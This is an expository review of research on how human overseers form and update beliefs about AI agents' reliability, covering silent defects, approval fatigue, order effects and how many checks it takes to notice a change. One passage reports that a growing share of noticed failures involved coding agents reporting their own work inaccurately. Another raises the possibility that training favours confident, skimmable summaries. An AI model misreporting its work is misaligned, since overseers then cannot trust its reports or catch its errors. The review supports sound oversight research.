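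Some recent evidence suggests that difficulty for humans and difficulty for a model match moderately well, at least within one subject. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on about 4,000 problems from a secondary school mathematics competition. They trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the model's chance of success from its internal activity before it answered. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty the probe predicted for the model was about 0.65 when the model used little reasoning and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length.

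Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as a model learns to solve problems that people find hard. Part of the measured divergence may have another cause, because the probe's own predictions also became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. Even so, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did at every level of reasoning. If larger models follow the same pattern, overseers who project human difficulty onto agents will predict failures less accurately as agents reason more.

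The match between what is hard for people and what is hard for models can be much worse across different kinds of task. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on tasks that economists use in experiments to make people exert effort. The models got every addition problem and 94 per cent of letter-decoding problems right, but they were weak at counting zeros, a visual search task that is less demanding for people. The match did hold for Sudoku, which was hard for the models as well.

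Warning people about specific weaknesses may help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports a user study in which people who learned about a model's failure patterns became better at anticipating its errors, although the accuracy of the human-AI team showed no improvement. An overseer who doesn't know an agent's failure patterns could reserve a few checks for work that seems too easy to get wrong. Ruth might then discover that her agent misreads charts, even if its success with the weekly faults had convinced her that it could do almost anything.

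## Overseers rarely see the evidence that would correct them

Ruth will find out that her agent misreads charts only if she checks some of its charts. The accounts based on frames, running estimates and projection all concern how an overseer interprets the evidence she has. According to the fourth account, she mostly lacks diagnostic evidence, meaning observations that would differ depending on whether the agent's work is sound or flawed. A report that the tests passed is not diagnostic if the agent would have written it even for flawed work.

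### The operator in the control room

The account goes back to industrial plants where a computer had taken over routine control and human operators watched it and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Operators therefore had to handle the hardest moments after losing the daily practice that would have prepared them.

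After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they forget what they don't use. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack their skills. Ruth wrote database changes for years before she used an agent, but a developer who uses one from the start may never learn what a bad change looks like.

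Automation can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly clogs, for example, a controller may keep opening the valve to hold the flow steady, so the operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that the most successful ones, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

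Mitchell and colleagues sum up the same problem in AI agents as "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents that keep asking for permission produce approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This may also make the agent worse, because developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If they count a tired overseer's approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, in a position paper that reports no experiment.

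They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way.

### How unchecked work comes to count as success

An overseer who never hears about some of an agent's errors will overrate it, as the learning account also predicts. If Ruth's agent gets 90 of every 100 tasks right and half of its errors are silent defects, which produce no visible sign, she will count 95 successes.

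Checking some of the work brings her count closer to the truth. If her checks never miss anything, then:

apparent reliability = r + (1 − r) × s × (1 − c)

Here r is the agent's true reliability, s is the share of its errors that are silent, and c is the share of its work that Ruth checks. In the first month she checks half, and the agent looks 92.5 per cent reliable. That is a good record, so in the second month she checks a fifth, and it looks 94 per cent reliable. In the third month she stops checking, and it looks 95 per cent reliable. The agent hasn't changed, but Ruth thinks it has improved, and each apparent improvement gave her a reason to check less.

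A worse agent can even look better. If a new version gets only 88 tasks right but ten of its 12 errors are silent, an overseer who doesn't check will count 98 successes.

If Ruth knew that half of the original agent's errors were silent, she could correct her count by doubling the number of visible failures. But she can learn that share only by checking tasks that seem to have gone well, and about one in 19 of these contains a silent defect. If she checks 20 of them at random, there is about a one in three chance that she will find nothing wrong. She would need to check 56 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defect.

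Developers' habits suggest that few make this effort. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere.

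Researchers who study agents in real use can also miss the failures that overseers don't notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and counted a failure when the developer pushed back. The overall failure rate fell over time, which could mean that agents had improved or that developers were noticing fewer failures. A growing share of the failures they did notice involved agents reporting their own work inaccurately.

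### Bugs that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Several described something like Ruth's three months. One checked the system's work at first, then stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it".

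The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. In each of six short tasks, a coding agent wrote a function, such as one that calculated what each club member owed. Participants could read and edit the code, test it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

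The researchers decided in advance what, if anything, would be wrong with the agent's first attempt at each task. Each round of three tasks included one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a blatant defect that failed the checks and had a comment exposing the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79 per cent) of the 43 they failed to fix. Seeing their results hardly lowered their confidence, which averaged 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

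These rates depend heavily on the bugs the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing function, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, fixing 57 per cent of silent defects compared with 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't.

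Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks they succeeded at (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on the repair.

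The researchers traced what people did in all 71 cases to see where checking broke down. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
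| Made only generic further checks | 23 |
| Tested for a problem the code did not have | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

The generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its own code. People did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so a manager who asked only whether they had checked would have been satisfied nearly every time. But in 34 of the 43 failures (coincidentally the same number as the confident ones), they produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect. This is the study's best support for the fourth account.

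It also means the estimate of what Ruth could learn from 20 checks was too generous, because it assumed she caught every defect she checked for. If she caught only half the silent defects, the chance of finding nothing in 20 checks would rise from one in three to nearly three in five.

### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a blatant one, compared with one of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. All they knew about the correct task was that its code had passed the checks, so a silent defect in its place would presumably have reassured them just as well.

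The 11 cases came from only six people, and the difference was barely statistically significant, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each bug was to find. But overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the blatant one in the round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

If the effect is real, it is hard to explain with a slowly changing estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, one success restores less than 3 of the 8 points that an estimate of 80 loses after a failure, so overseers should still be cautious. For them to lose nearly all their caution after one success, the learning rate would have to be much higher. It seems more likely that the failure briefly made overseers look more closely but did little to change their opinion of the agent.

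### A model that predicted nothing

Planted bugs in short functions may differ from the errors that agents make in longer work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an exercise once used to hire data scientists. The group had five each of designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. They had 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, and they thought aloud as they worked.

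The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a stand-in. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions, an error called label leakage. For example, an agent might label everyone who works long hours as a leaver and then "predict" who will leave from their working hours. Such a model can have a measured accuracy of over 90 per cent but provide no information about who will leave.

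Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of these models contained label leakage. None of those 11 people noticed, although four had high expertise in data science. Only two of the 20 participants showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage, and both were data scientists.

People who made more of the decisions themselves finished less of the task but understood more of what they had produced. Experts averaged 51 per cent on questions about their own work, compared with 22 per cent for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three had handed everything to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the output. Two designers who submitted complete notebooks also scored zero.

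Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the grades support this only weakly. Notebooks averaged 52 per cent for validity when participants left the implementation to the agent and 62 per cent when they steered it themselves, and only 17 notebooks contained enough work to grade. The researchers describe all their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

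Participants who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI before the session were more confident in the output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Two participants had the agent or its subagents review the work. Both submitted complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage.

### Was the evidence missing or misread?

These two studies do not fit a strict version of the fourth account, in which overseers fail because they cannot get the evidence. The programmers could open the code and run any test they liked. The professionals were told in their instructions that the data did not record who had left, yet eight of the 20 couldn't say afterwards whether it did. An accuracy of over 90 per cent should also have been a warning, since nobody had data on what the model was predicting, but it looks like success to someone who expects a good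 agent to produce a good model.

The professionals also reviewed a flawed notebook without any AI. Seventy per cent caught an error in how the analysis had selected people, which the text stated openly. But nobody noticed that the notebook explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the figure in the output was −0.005, practically zero. People seem poor at checking a claim against its evidence even when no agent is involved.

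In five of the programmers' failures, people produced evidence of the defect and misread it. In the first round, participants recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had evidence of it. In the second round, after seeing that some of their earlier work had failed, they recognised it in 19 of 20. The frame account explains this well, since a strange total is easier to dismiss if you think that code which passes its checks is correct. But the numbers are small, and participants had also had more practice by the second round. One participant seems to have learned as much about experiments as about agents, saying that the results had made them suspect a trap.

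The 23 cases of generic checking could support either account. These people did not see diagnostic evidence, but they could have produced it if they had known what to look for. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, and ran that test. To do that, the participant had to doubt that the example was enough.

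A cleaner test is to give people the same experience and vary only whether they learn the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this with advice chatbots rather than agents. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

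An adviser's record affected students only if they got this feedback. Among those who did, 67 per cent gave in to the adviser that had been right four times, and 21 per cent to the one that had been wrong four times. Among those who did not, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This strongly supports the fourth account, but two other results complicate it. During the first four conversations, students without feedback were harder to persuade of wrong answers than of right ones (48 per cent against 81), so they must have sensed that the bad adviser's arguments were weak. They rejected individual claims without becoming more sceptical of the adviser. In an earlier experiment, students had full feedback, and the last question was one they had been unsure about. After the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61 per cent adopted its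 answer to that question, when about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

So overseers seem to need feedback to learn how reliable an AI system is, at least when they can't judge its answers themselves, but feedback doesn't ensure that they will use what they learn. The other accounts are still needed to explain what people do with the evidence they get.

### When checking less is sensible

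Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked only important work, because checking everything would have cancelled out the time they saved. One of the programmers said the experimental tasks had felt low-stakes and so hadn't seemed worth much effort. Some of the missed defects may therefore reflect a reasonable choice by people for whom mistakes had no consequences.

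Ruth's figures show how skipping thorough checks could be right. If one in 19 apparently sound changes contains a silent defect and a thorough check takes 15 minutes, she will spend four and three-quarter hours checking for each defect she finds, or nine and a half if she catches only half of them. If a typical defect would take her an hour to repair later, she should spend her time on something else.

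Her employer may see it differently, because a corrupted customer record that takes up an hour of Ruth's time might lose the company a contract. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, weighing her own effort against what success and failure mean to her. In the model, further checking brings diminishing returns. They prove that a worker with accurate beliefs and no bias may still delegate more, and check less, than is good for the institution, so light checking doesn't prove that an overseer has the wrong mental model. A small difference in how well two workers can spot errors may lead one to do the task herself and the other to delegate it completely.

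However, Ruth's calculation depends on knowing that one in 19 apparently sound changes is flawed. If she has counted unchecked changes as successes, she will estimate that rate as close to zero, and no check will seem worth 15 minutes. She may be right to stop checking, but she won't be able to confirm that from the record she has afterwards. A few checks on randomly chosen work would therefore be worth making, even if the defects they caught did not alone justify the time.

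## Do first impressions last?

Suppose Ruth gives a new agent twenty jobs and learns the result of each. Fifteen succeed and five fail. According to the frame account, the order matters a great deal. If the failures come first, she will think the agent is careless and may attribute its later successes to easy jobs. If the successes come first, she will think it is careful and may explain the later failures away. Psychologists call this extra influence of early evidence a primacy effect. It is a form of anchoring, which means giving an early belief more weight than its evidence warrants.

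A running estimate with a fixed learning rate produces a recency effect, the opposite of a lasting first impression. In the example of Ruth's ten database changes, she will think worse of the agent if the failures come last than if they come first, while a Bayesian would reach the same estimate in either order.

The size of Ruth's first disappointment doesn't distinguish these accounts. Operators tend to react more strongly to a system's first failure than to later ones, which automation researchers call the first-failure effect. The delta rule also produces this pattern. An estimate of 95 falls by 9.5 points after one failure and by 8.6 after a second, because the operator already expects less. The accounts differ on whether the damage lasts once the agent starts doing well.

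### Evidence that they last

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues had students use an AI tool to search thirty cooking videos and decide whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 saw the tool's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first.

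Afterwards, the students estimated how accurately the tool detected particular items. Those who had seen its weaknesses first gave lower estimates for the items it was good at, and were less sure of those estimates. If they had kept a single running estimate of the tool's accuracy, they should have ended with the higher opinion, because they had seen its strengths most recently.

However, the two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates for the items the tool was bad at. Early failures seem to have made people overlook the tool's later strengths, but early successes did not have the same effect on how they saw its later failures, although a frame should be able to work in both directions.

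Students who saw the tool's strengths first also misjudged more of the rules. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the tool, which is plausible, but order made no difference to how many searches students ran for each rule. The strengths-first group may also have been tired when they reached the awkward rules, which came towards the end of their roughly twenty-minute task.

Neither group understood the tool well. When students predicted which video frames it would match to a search, they were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. About half of the students saw explanations of the tool's answers, which made them more confident in these predictions but no more accurate.

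A bad start may be harder to overcome with people who know the subject. In an earlier experiment, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), domain experts who saw the system do badly at first continued to trust it less, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw later. An expert can recognise an early mistake as a bad one, so Ruth might hold a first blunder in a database against the agent for longer than a new colleague would. Nourani and colleagues also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a model, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

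A first impression can also last because people stop paying attention to an aid's advice. *Most people don't trust automation*, a post on a Dalhousie University blog, describes an experiment in which an aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, even after the aid had become perfect. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, which used the same rise, trust stayed flat. One explanation in the post is that people learned early that the aid's advice wasn't worth considering. Such people may never notice that it has improved, so they would need no frame to explain away the good results.

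### Evidence that they fade

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house out of twelve that met a list of requirements. They could search by hand or ask an AI system for a suggestion. The system's advice was either always right or always wrong within a session, and each of eight groups got a different sequence of right and wrong sessions. Participants rated their trust in the system after each session.

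Trust recovered from a poor start. In the group that got one session of bad advice and then two of good advice, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Trust also fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one.

Behaviour recovered too. On the last task, 69 per cent of this group asked for the system's suggestion, the same share as in the group that had received good advice all along. People decided whether to ask before they saw the suggestion, so asking is a fairly good sign of what they expected. Of those who asked, 72 per cent submitted the suggested house, compared with 89 per cent in the group with consistently good advice. With only 26 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance or to the bad start.

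Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that first impressions matter. Their main evidence is that people who had one good session trusted the system more if that session came first than if it came last. But this comparison uses each person's average trust over all three sessions, and an early success can raise all three ratings, while a late one can raise only the last. For example, a Bayesian might start at 50 per cent, with a prior worth two observations, and count each session as one result. Her estimates would be 67, 50 and 40 per cent if the good session came first, and 33, 25 and 40 if it came last. Her final estimate is the same in both cases, but the averages are 52 and 33. A person with no bias towards early evidence would therefore produce the result they found.

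The three groups that got two good sessions did not differ significantly, whichever session was bad. The group that never got good advice behaved more in line with the fourth account. In that group, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54 per cent on the first task to 29 per cent on the last, so most of them would not have seen any later improvement in the system.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI screen 14 images for either military security risks or harm to children on social media. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, either severe or minor, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, at the end.

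Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a late minor error. Timing alone had a much smaller effect, with average trust of 3.11 after early errors and 3.01 after late ones. The significant contrasts between individual conditions all involved late severe errors in the military setting, and none of those listed compares a severe error at the end with the same error at the start. The study had only about 23 people in each of its 16 conditions, so it offers modest support for recency.

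The participants' comments suggest that some did more than adjust a number. One who saw an early error wrote that the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Another dismissed the thirteen correct answers that followed a first mistake, because the AI had shown that it could make substantial errors. A late severe error may have led others to reframe what they had seen, as the forty-second job did for Ruth. The frame account allows for such reframing, so it predicts that first impressions last only until something happens that people can't explain away.

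The largest of these studies found almost no order effect. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, object that Nourani and colleagues' students chose what to inspect and could not correct the tool. In their own first experiment, 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that a fictitious AI had drawn to mark a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed the same for a third.

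Final ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness averaged 3.06 out of 7 when it had improved and 3.13 when it had got worse. This is hard to reconcile with a running estimate with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which would typically take someone who started at 60 per cent to near 75 per cent after the improvement and near 45 per cent after the decline. The ratings are consistent with people weighing all the evidence equally, but also with people hardly keeping track of the AI's performance.

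People showed a slight primacy effect in their behaviour. When the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people's own placement overlapped with the AI's by 19 per cent if the AI had started badly, and by 24 per cent in each of the other groups. People who had seen early failures apparently deferred a little less when they were unsure, but they did not rate the AI any lower. In a second experiment, 354 people were told before their second session that the AI had been updated. Whether the first session had been good or bad had no significant effect on agreement or ratings in the second.

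### Does it depend on when people are asked?

These conflicts also appear outside AI. According to *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, studies of how people learn what causes what have variously found primacy, recency and no order effect. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an explanation, the belief-adjustment model. It holds that the order effect depends largely on whether people judge after each piece of evidence or only once, at the end.

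People who judge after each piece start from their current belief and adjust it:

after a failure: new belief = old belief − a × strength × old belief

after a success: new belief = old belief + b × strength × (100 − old belief)

Beliefs run from 0 to 100, and the strength of a result from 0 to 1. The constants a and b are a person's sensitivity to failures and successes, respectively. The higher the belief, the more a failure lowers it and the less a success raises it, which Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect. If every result has a strength of 1 and a equals b, these formulas are the delta rule. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) note that the model predicts strong recency when the evidence is mixed and no order effect when it all points the same way.

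People who judge only at the end anchor on their first impression and adjust it once, based on the rest of the evidence combined. Suppose an agent gets 80 per cent of its first twenty jobs right and 40 per cent of the next twenty. An overseer who anchors on 80 per cent and moves her estimate four tenths of the way to 40 will end at 64 per cent. If the order is reversed, she will end at 56 per cent, although the agent gets 60 per cent right overall in both cases.

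The prediction for repeated judgements has some support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was mixed, even among people who had been trained to understand the task. The model does less well at reconciling the studies of AI:

| Study | When people rated the AI | Evidence the model expects to win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
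| Nourani and colleagues | Once, at the end | Early | Early, but only for the tool's strengths |
| Freel and colleagues | Once, at the end | Early | Late, slightly |
| Pesenti and colleagues, first experiment | Once, at the end | Early | Neither |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | After each session | Late | Trust followed the latest session |

Hogarth and Einhorn allowed for exceptions. When information is complex, people may revise as they go, even unasked, which favours late evidence. In a long series, their attention flags, which favours early evidence. The first exception does not easily explain Freel and colleagues' result, because their 14 images seem no more complex than a search through 30 videos. Frequent requests for ratings also don't ensure frequent revision, since many ratings in Biswas and colleagues' data stayed the same.

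The delay between seeing the evidence and judging it may also matter. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that in earlier experiments, people generally gave more weight to the latest items when they judged soon after the last one, and to the earliest items when they judged much later. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* compared short and long timeframes, using a medicine that worsened a side effect. Early evidence had more influence than later evidence on most of the measures over the long timeframe, while there was no significant order effect over the short one. However, the difference between the two timeframes was not significant at the 5 per cent level on any of those measures.

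If delay does favour first impressions, most of the AI experiments would underestimate their influence. Nourani, Freel, Pesenti and their colleagues all questioned people straight after the task, and Tolmeijer and colleagues asked for ratings right after each session, even though their study lasted several days. Ruth, by contrast, may have to decide how closely to check an agent three weeks after she last used it.

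### An experiment with agents

A better test would show several hundred developers the same twenty jobs attempted by a coding agent, with the same five failures placed either first or last. Every developer would learn the true result of each job. Half would estimate the agent's reliability after every job and half only at the end. All of them would then review the same new jobs, some that day and some three weeks later, and the researchers would record what the developers checked.

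The failures would also have to matter equally in both orders. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust in a memory aid after each of 40 trials, and a failure lowered trust more when the final outcome was also bad. Under the projection account, the early and late failures would also have to be on tasks that people find equally hard.

If developers keep a simple running estimate of the agent's competence, late failures should count against the agent more than early ones in both groups. If they hold on to their first impression, early failures should count more in both groups, and developers should explain away results that don't fit. If Hogarth and Einhorn are right, early failures should count more in one group and late failures in the other.

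To test the fourth account, the researchers could let some developers choose whether to use the agent on each job, and show them its results only when they used it. If a bad first impression lasted only among these developers, the cause would be that they had seen too little of the agent's later work. The remedy would then be to show Ruth some of the agent's recent work, including work she had not asked for.

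The researchers would need to record behaviour as well as ratings, partly because asking people to rate their trust makes them reflect on it. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) warns that such reflection alone can change how people see an agent. Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people will do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 nurses and physicians trusted an AI's wrong recommendations less than its right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

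## Can overseers tell that an agent has changed?

The experiment with twenty jobs would work only if the agent stayed the same throughout, and real agents often change. Ruth's supplier can replace the model, rewrite the agent's standing instructions, or introduce a bug. Whether she notices depends on how she learns and on how much evidence the change produces.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose the agent has been getting 90 per cent of its jobs right and drops to 70 per cent overnight. Ruth checks some of its work and never misses a flaw. A failure is three times as likely from the worse agent (30 per cent against 10), so each failure multiplies the odds of a drop by 3. A success is a little less likely (70 per cent against 90), so each success multiplies the odds by about 0.78. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, and the average evidence from one check after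 the drop is:

evidence per check = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Here p is the old reliability and q is the new one. If reliability drops from 90 to 70 per cent, each check adds an average of about 0.154 to the evidence for a drop. The evidence has to total ln(20), or about 3, to favour a drop by 20 to 1, so Ruth needs about 20 checks on average. Typically, six of those would be failures.

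If the agent drops from 99 to 97 per cent, its error rate also triples, so each failure is as informative as before. But the worse agent fails on only 3 jobs in 100 instead of 30, so the evidence per check falls to about 0.013, and Ruth needs about 230 checks.

If she checks only one job in ten, the agent will do ten times as many jobs before she has her evidence:

| Drop in reliability | Checks needed | Jobs completed | Working days, at ten jobs a day |
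|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 99% to 97% | 230 | 2,300 | 230 |

In the first case, about 60 of the 200 jobs will be flawed, and Ruth will have caught six of them. In the second case, she will need most of a working year.

Even these figures are optimistic. If half the flaws are silent defects that her checks miss, a drop from 90 to 70 per cent will look to her like a drop from 95 to 85, and she will need about 43 checks. Odds of 20 to 1 may also not convince her, because if she started out thinking there was a one in 20 chance of a drop, they would only bring her to about even odds. The formula also assumes that she knows when the drop happened and how large it was, but she has to guess both.

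### Estimates that lag behind

The students in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) got far more evidence than Ruth gets. They used advice from an automated aid to identify ships on a map. After every ship, they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct.

In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships for two groups and stayed at 75 per cent for a third group. In another, it started at 90 per cent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for 40 ships, and then returned to 90 per cent for the last 80 ships. Nobody warned the students about the shifts.

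On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind the aid's true reliability and did not fully catch up. A period of low reliability continued to lower their estimates after the aid had recovered. It also weakened the link between how reliable they thought the aid was and how often they accepted its advice.

Yet the students also reacted strongly to the aid's latest answer. A simple delta rule has trouble producing both this reaction and the lasting influence of earlier answers, because a learning rate high enough for the first makes the influence of earlier answers fade quickly.

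### Learning at two speeds

Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight models using data from 240 people who had taken part in these two experiments or an earlier one. A two-speed delta rule performed best overall, coming first in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In this model, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of the aid's reliability. She normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign that the aid has changed and reports the fast one instead.

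For the group whose aid started at 95 per cent, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 30 points. If Ruth learned in this way and both her estimates stood at 95, one failure followed by one success would have these effects:

| Result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate she reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Failure | 92 | 62 | 30.4 | 62 |
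| Success | 92 | 75 | 17.2 | 92 |

One failure alarms Ruth, and one success almost completely reassures her. This could explain why the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to check more carefully straight after a blatant failure, but not once a sound result had followed. Her slow estimate would also explain the lag. If an agent fell from 95 to 55 per cent, that estimate would still average about 67 per cent after 40 checked results.

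In 2014, the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues proposed a rival model based on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". A person keeps her estimate until the results suggest that it is wrong. She then revises it in a way that is closer to reframing than to gradual correction, by deciding when the change happened and making a new estimate only from the results after that point. She may later decide that there was no change.

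Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best model for 83 per cent of people. In one condition, the "ain't broke" model was best for 37 per cent of them, the same share as the two-speed rule. The design of the rating scale may affect which model comes out best. In Gallistel's study, the slider stayed at the person's last answer, so leaving it there was easiest, whereas in the ship experiments it returned to 50 every time, so people had to give a fresh answer.

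Strickland and colleagues also suspect that experts may come to behave more like the "ain't broke" model, because after long experience they have little reason to revisit an estimate until something striking happens. If so, Ruth may be slower to notice a small change in her agent after a year of working with it than after a month.

A model with no learning fitted some people best. They made up 4 per cent of the clear cases in one condition and 47 per cent in the group whose aid's accuracy fell only from 90 to 70 per cent, with the other conditions in between. That group saw 40 results during the drop, about twice as many as an ideal observer would typically need to detect it. Some of them may not have been trying. Failing to learn also reduced their accuracy only a little, because the aid was right 85 per cent of the time overall, and someone who answered 85 throughout would never have been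 more than 15 points out.

Hardly anyone behaved like a Bayesian who assumes that reliability never changes. That model fit best in at most 9 per cent of the clear cases in any condition. Someone who makes this assumption can be very slow to notice a change. If an aid was correct 95 per cent of the time over 200 results and then 55 per cent of the time over 20 more, they would still estimate its reliability at about 91 per cent.

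### Missing an improvement

People can also fail to notice that a system has improved. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment described on Dalhousie University's blog. Its 98 participants did much the same blue-or-orange task as Holland and colleagues' participants, with the squares split 51 to 49 and each picture shown for 1.2 seconds. Trust fell among the 53 people whose aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent. It also fell among the other 45, whose aid got worse.

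Participants never learned the right answers, so they could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time on her own will disagree with a useless aid on half the pictures and with a perfect one on a quarter of them. If she trusts her own answers, even the perfect aid will seem wrong a quarter of the time. This would help explain why trust did not recover, though not why it kept falling. Participants' accuracy did rise as the aid improved, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time.

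In a second experiment, the aid started out 70 per cent reliable, and trust rose as the aid improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reasonably reliable. But they recruited the 49 people in this experiment separately instead of assigning them at random. These people also began with less trust than the group whose aid started at 50 per cent, which is odd if the better start explains why their trust rose.

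In an earlier experiment by Holland and colleagues, people's trust in an automated aid stayed flat as its reliability changed. They had received no feedback, which seemed a likely reason, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, gave 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still stayed flat whether reliability rose or fell, and it was higher throughout in the group whose aid had started out perfect.

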